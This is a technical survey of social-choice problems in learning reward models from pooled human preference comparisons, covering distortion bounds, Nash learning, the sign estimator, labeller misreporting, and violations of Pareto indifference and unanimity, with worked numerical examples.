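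For example, suppose half of users put a weight of 2 on brevity and −1 on humour, while the other half put 0 on brevity and 1 on humour. The average weights are 1 on brevity and 0 on humour. But if the two features vary independently and equally, the standard fit gives humour about a quarter of the weight it gives brevity. The users who dislike humour have stronger preferences overall, so their choices vary less and have less influence on the fit.

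Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in the limit of very strong preferences, the people who care most have no effect on the fit. Under their assumptions, a person's weight per unit of utility does approach zero in that limit, but the person's total influence does not. The table shows both quantities for people whose utility gaps between compared responses have different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of utility gaps | Weight per unit of utility | Total influence |
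|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

When preferences are weak, someone who cares twice as much has about twice the influence, so the fitted model roughly adds up utilities. When preferences are strong, everyone has about the same influence however much they care, which amounts to variance normalisation over the pairs in the training data. Pooled training therefore shifts from summing utilities towards summing variance-normalised utilities as people's choices become more consistent. Someone who thinks each person should have an equal say might welcome the shift, but a developer who wants to maximise total utility should not.

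### Why average utility can't be recovered

A better way of fitting the same pooled data would not solve the problem. In a population where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 4, people choose the response 51.7% of the time. They choose it at the same rate in a population where everyone gains 0.07. The average gain is −0.5 in the first population and 0.07 in the second, but the pooled data are the same, so no method that uses only choice rates can tell the two apart. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises whenever the function that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities is not a straight line.

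More answers from each person would help distinguish the two populations. If people answered the same question twice, with independent errors, 37% of the first population would choose the response both times, compared with 27% of the second. In practice, many people would remember their first answer and repeat it, so the developer would need different but related questions. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how many people have each kind of preference. A developer could then maximise any social welfare function, including Nash welfare.

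### Distortion

Even if the best response cannot be identified, one can still ask how much utility a method might lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst-case population. They assume that all people have utilities between 0 and 1 and the same choice sharpness, β.

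They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof uses a population in which one response is better than the rest but the data don't reveal it. Suppose β is 5, and 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The two groups cancel out, so every pair of responses splits people's choices evenly. A has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, but a method can only guess which response is A. If there are many responses, it will nearly always guess wrong.

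Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lowest possible distortion. It uses no reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, where each is trained to produce the response that people would choose over the other's. It returns a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. In the colour example, that policy always answers blue. If majorities preferred red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, the policy would give each answer a third of the time.

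The guarantee follows because the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that, for any two policies, the first's win rate against the second exceeds one half by at most β/4 times the first's average utility, minus (σ(β) − ½) times the second's. If the first wins at least half the time, the second's average utility is therefore at most D times the first's.

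For standard training with no limit on how far the model may move, the proof needs this kind of step twice, which gives an upper bound of D². When β is large, the true worst case is at least about β, which is twice the worst case for Nash learning.

| β | Nash learning (D) | Upper bound for standard training (D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The difference is much larger when the KL divergence from the starting model is limited. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. This distortion has no limit if the developer can choose which responses to pair.

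For example, let β be 10 and suppose that almost everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 0.02% of people value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B nearly always lose to C, but B's few supporters make it lose slightly less often, so B gets a higher reward than A if nearly all comparisons involve C. Suppose also that the starting model hardly ever produces C, and the limit stops training from changing that. Training can then only favor A or B, and it favors B, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high.

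This example requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model produces. Developers avoid that mismatch when they collect comparisons of the starting model's own outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be in that case.

Nash learning has the best guarantee, but it can still choose badly. In the example with the mild majority, there are only two responses and people choose the harmful one 51.7% of the time, so Nash learning picks it too. Brodkey and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the population as a whole. They aim to extend it to many overlapping groups at once, because training separately for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 learning problems.

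### The comparison of persons behind these results

These results depend on assumptions that already compare one person's utility with another's. If everyone's choices are assumed to be equally sensitive to differences in utility, two people who pick a response equally often must gain equally from it. This amounts to Argenziano and Gilboa's principle that one just-noticeable difference counts the same for everybody.

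Without that assumption, the same choice rates may not count against pooled training. Suppose the 30% who oppose the response lose only 1 but choose four times as sharply as the majority, perhaps because they read more carefully. The choice rates stay the same, but the average gain is now 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the positive reward is correct.

Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 is a further interpersonal comparison. It is weaker than range normalisation because nobody's utilities have to reach either end, but nobody can have more than 1 at stake. It also gives everyone the same zero, which the ratio in the definition of distortion requires. Take the 70/30 example again, with β at 4. Suppose each person in the majority values the response at 0.25 and the alternative at 0, while each person in the minority values them at 0 and 1. The averages are 0.175 for the response and 0.3 for the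 alternative, so choosing the response gives a ratio of 1.71. If the majority's values were 1 and 0.75 instead, their gain from the response and every choice rate would be the same, but the averages would be 0.7 and 0.825, and the ratio would be only 1.18.

A developer who cites a low distortion as evidence that a method serves people well should be prepared to defend the common scale too.

### The sign estimator

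Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss function, the sign estimator. It recovers the order of average utilities under the extra assumption that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who values a response more than average, another values it less by the same amount.

Suppose two responses have the same average utility. By symmetry, for each person who gains e from choosing the first response over the second, another loses e. They choose the first with probabilities σ(e) and σ(−e), which add to 1, so the pooled choice rate is one half. If the first response's average utility rises, everyone becomes more likely to choose it and the rate goes above one half. The majority choice therefore always has the higher average utility, even though the size of the majority is misleading.

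The sign estimator picks the reward function that ranks the chosen response above the rejected one as often as possible, ignoring the size of the gap between them. In the example about brevity and humour, where the two halves of the population lie on opposite sides of the average, it would correctly give humour no weight. Finding the best such function exactly is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation. Learning is also slower than in many statistical problems. Their bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

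The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other. The researchers fitted a utility function to each person's probabilities and treated the average of these functions as the correct answer. One measure of error is the angle between the learned function's feature weights and the correct ones, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation.

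| Measure | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the correct weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the correct average | 12% | 8% |
| Same, with 12 times the variance between people | 18% | 11% |

The simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. It did better than sorting people into two, three or five groups with separate reward models. But the correct answer in this test was an average that assumed everyone's choices are equally sensitive to differences in utility, and GPT-4o-mini may have made the simulated people more alike than real people are.

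The sign estimator doesn't help in the 70/30 example, where most people are slightly above the average and a minority is far below it. This violates the estimator's symmetry assumption, so it follows the 51.7% majority, just as the standard fit does. Critics of pooled training worry most about a small group with a great deal to lose, and that case is asymmetric by nature.

### Who supplies the labels

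So far, everyone has supplied the same amount of data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where people supply different amounts. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features and that users' questions resemble the training questions. Under these assumptions, if a model picks between two responses at the rate the fitted rewards predict, every person's expected welfare is the same as if one of each question's labellers were drawn at random and the model followed that labeller's choice.

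This is because, under these assumptions, the model affects a person's welfare only through the average, over questions, of its choice rates times the feature differences. The standard fit makes this average match the one computed from the labellers' choices. Someone who supplies twice as many labels therefore has twice the chance of deciding, and someone outside the labelling pool has no chance. If Ana labels only medical questions and Ben labels only letters, Ana decides the medical answers for both.

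Drawing a labeller at random does limited damage in the 70/30 example, because the model gives the harmful response only 51.7% of the time. Training the model to maximise reward can make that response much more common. If the starting model produces both responses equally often, the harmful response's share rises to 66% with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, and to 99.9% with λ = 0.01.

Labellers can also gain influence by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that doing so always benefits them. In the 70/30 example, people in the majority can more than double their influence by always choosing the response they prefer, while people in the minority can add only about 4% to theirs. If everyone exaggerates, the pooled choice rate rises from 51.7% to 70%. Once all labellers always choose the response they prefer, they gain nothing more by misreporting,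 but the fit no longer reflects how strongly they prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, which again involves a few people with strong preferences against a majority with mild ones.

That worst case did not arise in the four real datasets studied, and the losses were limited. In one dataset, 2,387 people chose between language-model responses. Some of them still did worse than if the model had picked responses at random, both under the standard fit and under a model that maximised total welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a floor on each person's welfare. The floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it, and a higher floor reduces average welfare more.

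A developer can also change people's weights through the training data. At the standard fit, giving a little more weight to one label may raise or lower total welfare, and these effects average to zero across all labels. If the weights maximized total welfare, each label's effect would be zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that by weighting each person's labels separately on each question, a developer can make the fit reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences. To do this, the developer needs a record of who supplied each label and an estimate of each person's preferences.

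## What learned reward models do to indifference and unanimity

A developer can reweight labels to produce a weighted average of the form Harsanyi's theorem requires, but ordinary training does not include this reweighting. Harsanyi derived that form from Pareto indifference (if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group), and it is not obvious that a learned reward satisfies this premise.

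A Bradley–Terry reward model preserves unanimous indifference between single responses, provided that the data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score. If everyone is indifferent between two responses, each person picks them equally often against any third response. The two then have the same Borda score, so the fitted model gives them the same reward.

Harsanyi's premise also covers lotteries, and a fitted reward model can violate it there. Suppose Ana and Ben compare four responses with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 0), where Ana's utility is listed first. Both are indifferent between a coin toss over the first two responses and a lottery that gives the third with probability 5/7 and the fourth otherwise. If their choice sharpness is 10 and every pair of responses is equally common, the fitted rewards are 1.50, 1.50, 1.86 and 0. The coin toss has an expected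 reward of 1.50 and the other lottery 1.33, a gap of 9% of the reward range. With a sharpness of 1, the gap is only 0.6% of the range.

Real training data are further from the ideal than this, and the failures are larger.

### Forced choices

Labellers usually have to pick one of two responses, so the data contain no ties. *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard loss for direct preference optimisation cannot handle a tied pair.

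If indifferent people choose at random, their labels are noisy but unbiased. After 100 such labels for one pair, the choice rate typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points, so the fitted reward gap is off from zero by about 0.2. Training with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 turns a gap of 0.2 into odds of about 7 to 1 between two responses that the starting model produced equally often.

The distortion is worse when indifferent people break ties the same way. Suppose 40% of people are indifferent and pick the longer response, while the rest split evenly. Then 70% of the labels favour the longer response, and the fitted reward gap is 0.85. A "no preference" button would prevent this. Halpern and colleagues note that a tie can count as half a vote for each response, which would make the gap in this example zero.

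*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) treats ties, abstentions, refusals and cases where someone cannot compare the responses as one kind of answer, but Pareto indifference applies only to ties. One way to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare is to improve one response slightly and ask again. Someone who was indifferent should now pick the improved response, but someone who could not compare the two may still be unable to.

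### What an even split can mean

When forced choices split evenly, very different populations could have produced them.

| Population | Picks the first response | Switches when asked again | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent and would say so | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone guesses but would still pick one | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with opposite utility gaps of 1 | 50% | 39% | 0% |
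| Two equal camps that never waver | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly which populations fit a given choice rate. For instance, if 70% of choices favour one response, the share of answers that would have been "no preference" could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

The fitted gap is zero in every row of the table. This is consistent with Pareto indifference, which requires a tie when everyone is indifferent but also allows one when camps disagree. A sum of utilities would also tie if the camps had equal and opposite stakes. But a developer who cares about inequality needs to know which row applies, and one comparison per person is not enough to tell.

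The proof needs only two responses. Suppose response y gives everyone a utility of 2, while y′ gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. With a sharpness of 1, the first half pick y′ 73% of the time and the second half pick it 27% of the time, so the choices split evenly overall. They also split evenly in a second population where the utilities of y and y′ are swapped. Nash welfare selects y in the first population and y′ in the second, but the data are the same, so no method can be right about both. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues proved a similar result for people whose utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, so assuming that structure does not help.

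Comparisons can hide differences in average reward in the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), like the paper by Gölz and colleagues, constructs a population whose opposed types cancel out in every comparison, even though one response has the highest average reward.

### Richer questions

Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. If a person's repeated answers are independent given their preferences, the difference between these rates depends only on how much preferences vary between people. In the table, this difference is zero for the first two populations, 11 percentage points for the mild camps and 50 for the camps that never waver. A developer needs a "no preference" option as well as repeated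 questions, because only the option separates the first population from the second.

In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues sorted questions into those with mostly noise, those with lasting disagreement and those with many hidden ties. For differences as large as the simulated ones, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the method will sort a single question correctly after roughly 36,000 single choices, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with the extra option. The simulation needed far less data, sorting the questions reliably with 512 single choices and at most 64 answers of each richer kind. Single choices alone did little better than chance. In practice, a developer would have to collect the richer answers for a small sample of pairs.

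Another remedy is to show people three responses and ask for the best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that utilities follow a normal distribution across people and may be correlated between responses. If all responses have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations are. But suppose two of the three responses are rewordings of each other that each person likes equally. Half the people then pick the third response, and a quarter pick each rewording. If tastes for the three were independent and equally variable, each response would get a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices can determine the correlations, while pairwise choices cannot. An and Du report that Chidambaram and colleagues also recommend richer feedback, such as "ternary" preferences, because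 binary labels can mix up the preferences of different groups.

None of these questions measures anyone's zero point or unit, since changing either doesn't affect which of two or three responses a person likes best. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues can recover a common scale because they assume a normal distribution. Nash welfare still needs a zero point. If the people who get 2 from y and 1 from y′ instead get 12 and 11, they make the same choices, but the product now favours y′ by 33 to 24. Richer questions can show who disagrees with whom, but an egalitarian developer still has to decide how well off each person is.

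Some preferences do not appear in comparisons of single responses. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a task in which a system gives each of two goods to one of two recipients. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one good, but does not mind who gets which. This person therefore has no preference when asked who should get either good alone. A reward model fitted to those answers gives the same total reward for giving one recipient both goods as for giving each recipient one. If everyone is an egalitarian of this kind, the model records every answer correctly but still treats these two policies as equal, which nobody does.

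### Features nobody cares about

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference that people show on some prompts can affect scores on others. Suppose people pick the longer of two explanations 73% of the time, but are indifferent to length when they ask for a fact. If the model scores length the same way on both kinds of prompt, and the data contain equal numbers of each, the pooled choice rate is 61.6% and the model adds 0.47 to the longer response's score on every prompt. With λ = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a longer factual answer by about 110.

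If people really are indifferent to length, long factual answers harm nobody unless length competes with something people do care about. Suppose everyone prefers the more accurate of two factual answers, and the model has correctly learned that the difference is worth 0.3. If the less accurate answer is longer and gets a bonus of 0.47 for its length, it still scores 0.17 higher. A reward that favors one of two things people are indifferent between can therefore go against a unanimous preference about something else.

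Near-copies cause a related problem, because the fitted rewards depend on how many wordings of each answer are among the candidates. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each candidate response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies then split the weight that one would have had alone. But the developer has to choose the measure of closeness, and so decides which responses count as the same, whereas Pareto indifference would leave that decision to the people who use the responses.

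### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

If a model can give every response its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference. When everyone ranks A above B, A beats each third response at least as often as B does, so A has a higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee fails when the reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and a wide class of other convex losses.

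Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simplified example with one person and three responses. The numbers below illustrate it. The person's utility is the second feature plus half the first. The model has one weight for each feature, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.998 for the first feature and 0.055 for the second.

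| Response | Features | Person's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person prefers response c to response b, but the reward ranks b higher. Response a beats both, and both comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature reduces the loss on them. Responses b and c are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the loss.

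The limit on the weights is artificial, and without it larger weights could fit all three comparisons. But when people disagree, the loss keeps the weights small, because a large gap between two responses' scores greatly increases the loss for everyone who prefers the lower-scoring one.

A version of Ge and colleagues' example shows what can go wrong. For 60% of people, utility is the first feature plus three times the second, and for the other 40%, it is minus the first feature. Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse. The best linear fit has a weight of 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second, which makes it a negative multiple of the minority's utility. On these three responses, reversing the minority's ranking gives the majority's ranking, so the fit cannot distinguish opposing the minority from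 agreeing with the majority.

We now add a close copy of each response. In the copy of the third response, we slightly reduce the first feature and increase the second by half as much, so that everyone prefers the copy to the original. If the copies are close enough to the originals, this one unanimous comparison barely affects the fit, and the learned reward still ranks the original higher.

This reward satisfies Pareto indifference because it is a weighted sum of the two camps' utilities, but it violates strong Pareto because it gives the minority a negative weight.

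The mistake is tiny for the copies because they are close to the originals, but it grows with distance. A response with features (−2, 1) would be worth 1 to the majority and 2 to the minority, compared with 0 for the third response, but the original fit scores it at −0.54. A reward model that makes only slight mistakes on its training data can therefore badly misjudge new responses, and training may produce or avoid those responses because of their scores.

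Hollender and Kraiczy extend the failure to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters. The proofs use enough disputed responses to determine the shape of the fitted function, then add a unanimous pair at a point where the function slopes the wrong way. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction takes 112 responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers fail too. These results show that every such model of a fixed size fails on some dataset, but not that a large model will fail on a particular one, and a developer may be able to avoid a given counterexample by enlarging the model.

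Unanimity is rare among thousands of labellers, but Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that violates unanimity in that setting could prefer a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

### Restoring unanimity

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under idealised conditions, a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the training data. The comparisons must cover all directions in feature space evenly, the two responses being compared must always be the same distance apart, and at least two people must want different things. A person's loss then depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and its angle to that person's own weights. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, one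 could turn its weight vector towards the direction everyone likes, keeping its length fixed, so that its angle to every person's weights shrinks. That would lower everyone's loss, so the original reward was not the best fit.

Developers can make all comparisons equally long by rescaling the feature differences. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy also give a case where the directions are uniform but unanimity fails because the lengths vary.

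Ge and colleagues change the rule instead of the data. Their method ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, but considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It works if a linear reward could produce each person's own ranking. The method has to require unanimity explicitly because, as they also prove, no linear rule based only on majority preferences can guarantee it.

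Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and minimise the total size of the corrections needed to respect unanimous preferences, and majority preferences where they are consistent. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order. If everyone ranks the response with value 1 first, value 2 second and value 0 third, and each response must beat the next by at least 0.1, the smallest total correction is 0.15, all of it added to the response with value 1, with a weight of 0.05 on the feature. The scores are then 0, 0.2 and 0.1.

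The size of the correction measures how far people's preferences are from anything the features can express. In the worst case, it grows with the required margin times the square of the number of responses. A correction for one response does not help score a new one, so developers can use only the linear part on new responses. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the mistakes that part makes on its own. On a dataset of real people's judgements, this method violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

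### Coarse and rich representations

A reward model typically turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that. Responses with the same embedding get the same reward, even if everyone prefers one of them. Dong, Yu and Poupart argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that a richer embedding removes these forced ties but exposes disagreements that no single score can represent.

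In their example, three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of choices favour the first over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. A model given only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it predicts an even split between them. A model given both features can distinguish all three, but still cannot fit the choices. Each two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

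Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no scores can fit. A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but, under mild assumptions, raises a lower bound on the agreement cost. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

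Calling this a "tradeoff" overstates what the theory shows. In the three-response example, both models do best by predicting 50% for every pair, so they have the same lowest total loss. The richer embedding only moves that loss from one part to the other. More generally, a richer embedding cannot worsen the best possible fit if it keeps all the old information and the model can ignore the new information. The higher totals in the experiments presumably came from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scoring function. These are good practical reasons to avoid an oversized embedding, but they do not show that merging responses makes preferences easier to represent accurately.

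The ideal embedding for Pareto indifference would merge exactly the responses that everyone considers equally good. A coarser embedding forces ties where people have preferences, and a finer one lets the reward depend on differences nobody cares about, such as length. Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best compromise.

### How much a near miss matters

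No learned reward will satisfy Harsanyi's premises exactly, so it matters whether his conclusion survives small violations. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that it does. Suppose that whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group's expected scores for them differ by at most a tolerance t. Then some weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, is within t/2 of the group's score for every option. The converse also holds. If the group also never scores an option more than t below another that no one prefers to it, the weights can all be zero or positive.

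In one of Nascimento's examples, two people disagree about the first of three outcomes but are both indifferent between the second and third. The last two could be short and long versions of the same answer. If the group scores them at 0.9 and 1, the tolerance is 0.1. Scoring both at 0.95 removes the violation and changes no score by more than 0.05.

The theorem applies well to the four responses that Ana and Ben compared when the sharpness is 10. Among lotteries that leave both people indifferent, the largest gap in expected reward is 0.17. Weighting each person's utility by 1.33 and adding 0.08 gives the responses scores of 1.41, 1.41, 1.94 and 0.08, all within about 0.08 of the fitted rewards. A system that picks the response with the highest reward can lose at most 0.17 on this weighted sum.

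With a KL penalty, the same error can matter much more. If a reward is within t/2 of a weighted sum, training on the reward instead of the sum can change the odds of producing one response rather than another by a factor of up to e^(t/λ). For t = 0.17, that factor is about 5 when λ is 0.1 and more than ten million when λ is 0.01.

The tolerance is in units of the reward, so it means little until compared with the range of rewards. If it is as large as that range, the theorem permits any reward. In the example about length, it is at least 0.47, more than the 0.3 that accuracy was worth. A developer could get a lower bound for a real model by collecting pairs of responses that everyone marks "no preference" and measuring the largest reward gap within any pair. The true tolerance could be much higher, because Harsanyi's premise also covers lotteries and whole policies.

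Policies are a serious problem if different people label different prompts. Suppose Ana labels only medical questions and Ben labels only letters, and the reward accurately records the labeller's gain from each of two changes to the model.

| Changes to the model | Ana | Ben | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical answers only | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Letters only | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | −2 | −2 | 2 |

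Making both changes has the highest reward, although Ana and Ben would both rather make neither. This violates their unanimous preference by 2, the reward's entire range, so Nascimento's theorem gives no useful guarantee. Yet the reward fits each prompt's labels perfectly, and testing one kind of prompt at a time would reveal no violation.

Even a tolerance of zero does not protect people with a lot to lose. In the earlier example, where 70% of people gained 1 from a response and 30% lost 4, pooled training favoured the response by 0.07, even though the response lowers average utility. That reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.07 on a majority member's utility and 0 on a minority member's, so it satisfies Pareto indifference and never ranks an option below one that is worse for somebody and better for nobody.
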